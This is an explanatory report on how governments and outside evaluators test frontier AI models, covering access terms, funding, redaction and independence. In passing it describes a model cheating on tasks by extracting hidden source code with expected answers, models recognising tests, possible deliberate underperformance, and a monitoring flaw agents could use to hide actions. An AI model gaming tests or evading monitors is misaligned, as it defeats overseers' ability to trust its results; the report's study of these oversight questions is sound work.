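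Developers may refuse to share a model early, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. If a developer refused, the agency could presumably benchmark the model only after release. The order's benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as covered. The government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test such a model before release.

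The classified process and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework at about that time. The White House had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

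### NIST's tests on blind data

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced a more open kind of testing on 27 July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme addresses the common problem of models scoring well because the test questions leaked into their training data. NIST keeps its datasets away from developers so that they cannot train on them.

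Researchers can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can also submit their own models to compare them with others. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and are for models that handle both images and text.

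These evaluations do not test for dangerous capabilities. A high score in genomics could show that a model is useful to scientists without showing whether it could help make a weapon. NIST warns that early results may not predict how a model performs elsewhere, and that publishing a result doesn't mean the government approves of the product. But hidden questions would be just as useful in a test of dangerous capabilities, if the developer could not record them when the tester sent them to the model.

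### The EU AI Office as a tester

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission's AI Office has the power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents don't provide enough information, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers were to start in August 2026.

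Article 92 allows the Office to inspect frontier models but does not require it to test every one before release. The Office can also judge a developer's own tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that their results also hold outside the test.

The Office has some practical experience from the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. A legal right to access a model is useful only if the Office has or can hire people who can elicit the model's abilities.

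### What the international network does

Ten members share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their three joint testing exercises revealed problems that a single institute could have missed, such as unreliable automatic scoring in Kiswahili.

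In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first shared guidance, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. *Best Practice* advises them to define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it. It also advises them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, and to record every change they make while eliciting the model's abilities.

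The guidance also says that, to compare models fairly, evaluators should always score answers in the same way but need not always use the same prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. To find out what each model can do at its best, testers have to adapt the prompt to each one. Using identical prompts makes the comparison neater but may lead testers to underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

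The guidance covers only a small part of the work of evaluating dangerous capabilities. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, uplift trials, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. The omission of agent tests is particularly important. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result of a task, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way. The network plans to work on agents next.

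### Objections to relying on governments

**Developers can withdraw their cooperation.** Outside the EU, a developer can stop sharing its models, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, since a government can test for threats that they cannot study themselves. OpenAI has publicly asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that voluntary access works when relations are good, but they don't show what a developer would do if a test threatened an important launch. A law would make refusal harder, but testers would still need advice from the developer's staff on how to get the best out of the model, and a reluctant developer could provide access without much help.

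Access also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. Transformer describes how the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over.

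**Political priorities change.** In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

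The centre's testing has continued under two presidents with very different views on AI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it could still be ignored.

**Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.** Under the executive order, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the government should explain decisions this important in public.

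Some secrecy is necessary, since attackers could learn from a published weapons test, and the test would soon leak into training data. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test while withholding dangerous questions and ways around safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the classified standards. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, and the government would still make the final decision. Neither proposal would require the NSA to publish a dangerous test, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to have no outside check.

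**Governments have too few testers.** CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer also counts a loan, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026. By its count, the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The UK shows that a government can afford a serious testing team if it wants one. The June bill would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, although an earlier draft of another bill proposed $100 million.

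A small team can still be useful if it does what others cannot. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what government testing is for if developers test their own models and hire outside evaluators. One answer is the division of work proposed earlier, in which government testers lead on classified threats, repeat critical tests such as those for network attacks, and leave the rest to others.

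**A government doesn't sell models, but it may want its own country's companies to lead in AI.** CAISI's agreements are partly meant to inform the government about international competition, and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to another department for this reason. The dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also be hostile to one of its own companies, which could bias a test against that company.

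Institutes in other countries can provide a check. The UK institute has found flaws in leading American models, and the developers published its findings in their system cards after CAISI had stopped publishing its own. But the UK institute also needs the developers' permission to test, and an American company could decide that one government test is enough.

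## Keeping an outside evaluator independent

An outside evaluator, like most government testers, needs the developer's permission to test a model and will probably need it again for the next one. This gives it a reason to soften a bad result even if nobody asks it to. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", but they can do that only if they are free to contradict the company in public.

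The developer and the outside evaluator can protect the evaluator's independence by agreeing in writing, before work starts, on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who picks the methods, who owns the analysis, who may publish it, and who may redact it and on what grounds.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers most of these questions. SecureBio, an outside evaluator and forum member, helped write the standard and has published how it applies it to every model it assesses. The practices fall under five headings: getting enough access and resources, minimising conflicts of interest, keeping control of the analysis, describing methods and results openly, and protecting sensitive information. None covers who chooses the evaluator. The practices are also commitments by the evaluator, so they don't bind a developer unless its contract includes the same terms.

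### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators, which experts see as a problem for independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, the companies could control the access evaluators depend on and so gain leverage over what the evaluators report.

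Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text doesn't explain how to carry it out.

In their comparison of auditors, Stein and colleagues suggest having a public body appoint the evaluator, as the EU's AI Office can already do for its own investigations. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can still limit its leverage over the evaluator, for example by making the appointment for a fixed term that covers several models. This would make it harder to drop the evaluator after one unwelcome report.

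A developer can also publish its criteria for evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise in assessing frontier models and for independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators can be fully operationally independent, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

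### Who pays

| Way of paying | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | The evaluator has no fee to lose | It needs donors, and still needs the developer's permission |
| Costs only | The evaluator makes no profit from the work | It may come to rely on the money to keep its staff |
| Commercial contract | A firm can hire people as demand grows | It wants the next contract |
| Pooled or public fund | No single developer decides the evaluator's income | Whoever runs the fund has influence over the evaluators |

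METR takes no payment for its evaluations. According to its *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for. METR can afford to refuse payment because it has donors. Its *Updates* records funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, although the donors may be spreading the money over several years.

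Evaluators who refuse payment can still feel pressure to stay on good terms with developers. METR and Redwood Research received no fee for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but they told readers that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this worry had influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings.

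SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no funding for other work. Each public report discloses which funding arrangement applied. SecureBio never accepts money that depends on the result, and it doesn't let developers control its research, through funding or otherwise. Having its costs covered helps a small non-profit that lacks METR's donors. But those costs include salaries, so if one developer covered most of them, SecureBio could hardly afford to lose that developer's business.

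In September 2026 Anthropic also turned to a commercial firm, naming Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them as an adversary would, and assessing whether they behave as intended. It presumably charges for this, although Reuters' reports give no price. A large consultancy can supply staff that non-profits lack, and it can do honest work for a fee if the developer has to pay whatever the result.

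An evaluator's other business with a developer may be worth more than the evaluation fee. A consultancy might also advise the developer, or earn money by installing the developer's models for other clients, and it could lose that business if it wrote a harsh report. Stein and colleagues found similar conflicts among auditors that public bodies had appointed. Evaluators should therefore disclose all their business with the developer, and developers should not hire evaluators that do a lot of other business with them. SecureBio already discloses potential conflicts other than funding.

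With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would not depend on satisfying one developer. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would jointly pay into. It describes donations as too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. METR's $71 million is a partial answer, but donors who support a well-known evaluator may not support a new one.

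Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. But developers fund the Forum, so if it also decided which evaluators received grants, the companies would still be choosing their evaluators collectively. An independent board could make those decisions instead. A government could also run the fund, but then evaluators' income would depend on politicians, whose priorities have already disrupted CAISI's work.

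Until such a fund exists, the safer choices for dangerous-capability evaluations are to pay the evaluator nothing or to cover only its costs. A commercial contract can be acceptable if the fee is fixed in advance and the evaluator has the right to publish a bad result.

### Who picks the methods and owns the analysis

SecureBio keeps control of its methods and of how it analyses, interprets and writes up the evidence in its public reports. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before have similar control, including over their criteria and conclusions. OpenAI says the company and the evaluator should agree on scope and access before testing, and that the evaluator should then control its findings.

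Agreeing on the scope first can matter more than the choice of methods, because an evaluator might be free to use any method but only on a question that the developer knows to be safe. The contract should therefore let the evaluator publish what it asked to examine and what the developer refused. SecureBio does something similar when it states in its public report that its access was too limited to assess some part of a model's abilities or safety.

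An evaluator also has to keep control of its test materials, so that developers cannot train on them. SecureBio has several protections:

- It keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, entirely to itself. If a model does much better on the tasks that SecureBio has shared than on the holdout set, it may have seen the shared ones in training.
- It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked task easier to find.
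- It doesn't give companies the solutions or scoring information for its private evaluations.
- It reports overall statistics, so that a developer cannot find out which tasks a model failed and train on those.
- It forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations.

Developers usually see a report before publication, and their comments can improve it. SecureBio sends drafts to developers so that they can identify confidential business information. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on Hugging Face. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

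Even a change of emphasis can affect what a reader remembers from a long report, so it would be better to limit the developer's comments to factual errors and confidential information, and to let it publish any disagreement as a separate reply. The evaluator can then correct its mistakes without negotiating its conclusions.

### Who may publish and who may redact

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had begun to change.

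Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, although the company did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report can be close to a right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract defines everything the evaluator learns inside the company as confidential, the developer can in practice veto its publication.

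Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm. It identifies harmful information with its BioTIER prompts or by consulting academics, governments and civil society. A developer cannot use either reason for withholding material to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

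Three of METR's recent projects had weaker terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public version, so a company could keep such information out by not approving it.

In the second project, carried out in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore cannot tell whether anything was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

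METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

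Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders may struggle to judge this reason, since keeping the same information secret may protect both the public and the company's profits. In its October announcement, Anthropic had argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can instead study the material and publish their conclusions with the evidence they are able to share.

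Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this relies too heavily on private judgement. She writes that the science of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the danger. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards without seeing the evidence behind the experts' judgements.

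METR's November report supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that was hardest to interpret. Anthropic's argument is stronger for tests related to biological weapons, but even there an evaluator can usually publish its conclusion and describe the kind of evidence it had to leave out.

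A contract should therefore list the permitted grounds for redaction and let the evaluator disclose every redaction, explain how it affects the conclusions, and say whether the evaluator agrees with it. The contract should also name someone to settle disputes. A developer will tend to define a trade secret broadly, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soon stop objecting.

Evaluators have proposed similar conditions themselves. In September 2026 they published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff and timely publication of assessments, and that readers be told about any redactions or limits on access.

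Developers' fear of leaks could conflict with these proposals. One person told Reuters that the companies had discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators couldn't hold private interviews with an observer present. A ban on working for two companies at once would make it harder to compare them and leave an evaluator more dependent on its host company. Applying the ban to individuals rather than whole organisations would reduce that harm while still making leaks less likely.

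### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend.

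METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Reuters describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

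Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed. For METR's report of 5 November, three weeks later, Anthropic had a much broader right to redact any non-public information. That assessment may have begun under older terms, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise. But such a broad right lets a company withhold a lot of information without vetoing any conclusions.

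News reports differ on what METR can see. Reuters' longer account lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. If METR can see the architecture, it can check whether a new design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, even if it cannot publish the details. Without that access, it would have to rely on what Anthropic says.

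SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. One of the most important dangerous capabilities is therefore reviewed under the weakest publication rights. If Anthropic refused to approve publication, SecureBio would have to choose between its contract and its principle of publishing independently. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

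### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access", including to source code, training data, monitoring systems and some of its researchers. Each organisation has a specific job:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
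- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.
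- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make models safer, but helping OpenAI's researchers is not an independent check on them.

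Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both reports will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

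OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

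The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour or misunderstanding as fact, and a formal attestation puts OpenAI on record. But the rule lets OpenAI decide what happens to the claims that are hardest to prove. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody talked, and it could often guess who, because Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees who know this may keep their doubts to themselves.

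| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert human control |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Pre-approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
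| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, but informal statements need attestation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge it publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect |

### Whether the companies kept their promises

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. An employee can read internal discussions, ask questions of colleagues on other teams, and notice problems that nobody assigned them to find. An embedded evaluator would need much the same freedom for their access to be "employee-like".

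Anthropic has largely kept this promise for METR. The main doubts are about the architecture and how much evidence METR will be able to publish. Anthropic has not kept the promise for SecureBio, whose access and publication rights are far more limited.

OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find out what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, objected that employee-level access is different from being hired to do a specific job.

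Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't define it, so OpenAI may well satisfy the Accord while falling short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a first step and calls the partners credible, but fears that OpenAI is backing away from Altman's stronger pledge.

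### Bank examiners and the limits of six people

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR's staff can follow how the company makes decisions over time, which an evaluator who sees only a finished model could not do.

The comparison with bank inspectors fails because METR lacks their authority. A bank inspector works for a regulator, which doesn't need the bank's invitation. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it cannot order the company to fix a problem. Its only real power is to publish what it finds, so a limit on publication weakens METR far more than it would weaken a regulator that can act on a secret report. The EU's AI Office, which has a legal right to access, is closer to the banking model.

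In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that the comparison with bank examiners also counts against Anthropic, because six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, he says, have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the internal documents that employee-level access brings, while also trying to design its own evaluations.

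Six people cannot examine everything, but a small team can still find serious flaws. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. In three weeks, the two found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. If two people can find that much in three weeks, others have probably missed more. A bad finding from six people is therefore strong evidence, but a clean report is only weak evidence about anything they did not have time to examine.

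A report that finds no problems is more convincing when the assignment is narrow. Apollo's six people have four months to test four claims, while METR's six have to follow risks, incidents and practices across a whole company. But a narrow assignment also gives the developer more influence over what goes unexamined. METR can partly solve this by choosing a few questions itself and telling readers which ones it left out. It has promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work in its report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

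Krell would rather have the six evaluators than none, but he wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable. Rotating them, as bank regulators do, would also reduce the risk that they grow too close to the colleagues they judge. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and both steps would need more of them.

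## Setting the access, information and time an evaluator gets

An evaluator that is free to publish can still miss a dangerous ability if it has only a week and sees only the model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the terms of access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how long it has.

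They distinguish three depths of access to the model itself:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send prompts and read the output. It can include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a helpful-only version, snapshots from different points in training, and a way to switch off the classifiers.
- **Grey-box access** also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on its own data and see some of its internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or part of a word.
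- **White-box access** opens up the whole model, including its activations, the internal signals it produces while processing text. The evaluator can also fine-tune it towards any goal.

The information an evaluator gets covers the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own test results, and the model safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For training data, it might list only the topics it excluded, or let the evaluator search the dataset.

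Evaluators also get information from people. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared existing internal documents, answered METR's questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this private evidence.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

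| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with the chain of thought and a helpful-only version | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds activations and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the product's standing instructions, statements about internal results, how the safeguards work | Adds the methods behind the internal results and the product's detailed settings | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
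| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Still larger jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails, because one well-documented case is enough. If it finds nothing, it can conclude only that its own prompts and tools did not reveal a problem. At AL2, it can also estimate what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model, and measure rare behaviour more precisely. At AL3, it can also search for abilities that the model never shows in its answers, but it still cannot prove that none exist.

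The case for AL3 is the least tested. The evidence for it comes from models with public weights, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may now provide some experience of this.

The levels are also less consistent than they appear in the table. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet they give AL1 the same 20 days as AL2. They took the 20 days from the EU's code of practice, and elsewhere they say this is long enough to design tests properly.

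Some evaluators get no access before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 early. An evaluator without early access has to test the commercial product and can find dangers only after customers have the model. The product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits can leave too few attempts for reliable statistics.

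Open-weight models are an exception because an evaluator can get white-box access by downloading the weights, without asking anyone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Three of them, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. But an evaluator that works this way lacks the developer's private information about training and internal tests.

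### Why black-box access is insufficient

Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with the right prompt. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities could instead calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer. This works well for short answers but is much less useful for a long task that a model could complete in thousands of different ways.

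How much access an evaluator needs depends on the threat it is testing for. Someone who misuses a public chatbot has only black-box access, so a thorough black-box test of the helpful-only version covers much of that threat. A thief who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, and so can a customer if the developer sells fine-tuning. To test for those threats, an evaluator needs to fine-tune the model too. An evaluator needs white-box access most when it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, because the model's answers alone may not reveal this.

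### How limited access leads to wrong conclusions

A false negative is a dangerous ability that the evaluator fails to find. A common cause is that the model's safeguards make it refuse, so some outside cyber evaluations use models with lowered safeguards, as OpenAI (2026) explains. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

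Evaluators can also miss an ability by testing a model without the tools an attacker would have. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that cannot describe a working cyberattack in one answer may still carry one out if it can run code, read the error messages and try again. The harness, which is the program that connects a model to its tools, can greatly change the score. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness for GPT-5.6 Sol.

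An outside evaluator may not know that the developer has better tools or prompts. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also assured METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR could not easily check either statement, but written assurances are still worth asking for because they make it harder for a developer to keep quiet about a contradictory result.

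A model may also behave well only because it has recognised the test, and an evaluator that sees only its answers cannot tell. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, and saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A developer that provides only the answers, or a summary of the reasoning, may withhold the evidence the evaluator needs to interpret a good result.

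Even the raw reasoning is reliable only if the developer has not trained the model to make it look harmless, so an evaluator needs to know how the model was trained. METR was reassured that OpenAI avoided training against the chain of thought, monitored internal use and shared the incidents it found. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might just be better at hiding them. It said an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

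False positives, in which the evaluator overestimates a dangerous ability, are probably less common, since a success usually leaves a record that someone can check. But METR came close to one when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

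| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

An evaluator that saw only which tasks the model had passed could have reported the highest of the three numbers. METR considered none of them reliable, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Readers therefore have to trust those scores too.

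### How much time evaluators need

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. By late 2026 some had more time, but the longest projects were not pre-release tests of a single model.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release, 2025 | About one week |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, 2026 | About three weeks |
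| METR's pilot with four companies, 2026 | Four-week assessment window |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | About 11 weeks |
| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, announced in 2026 | Four months planned |

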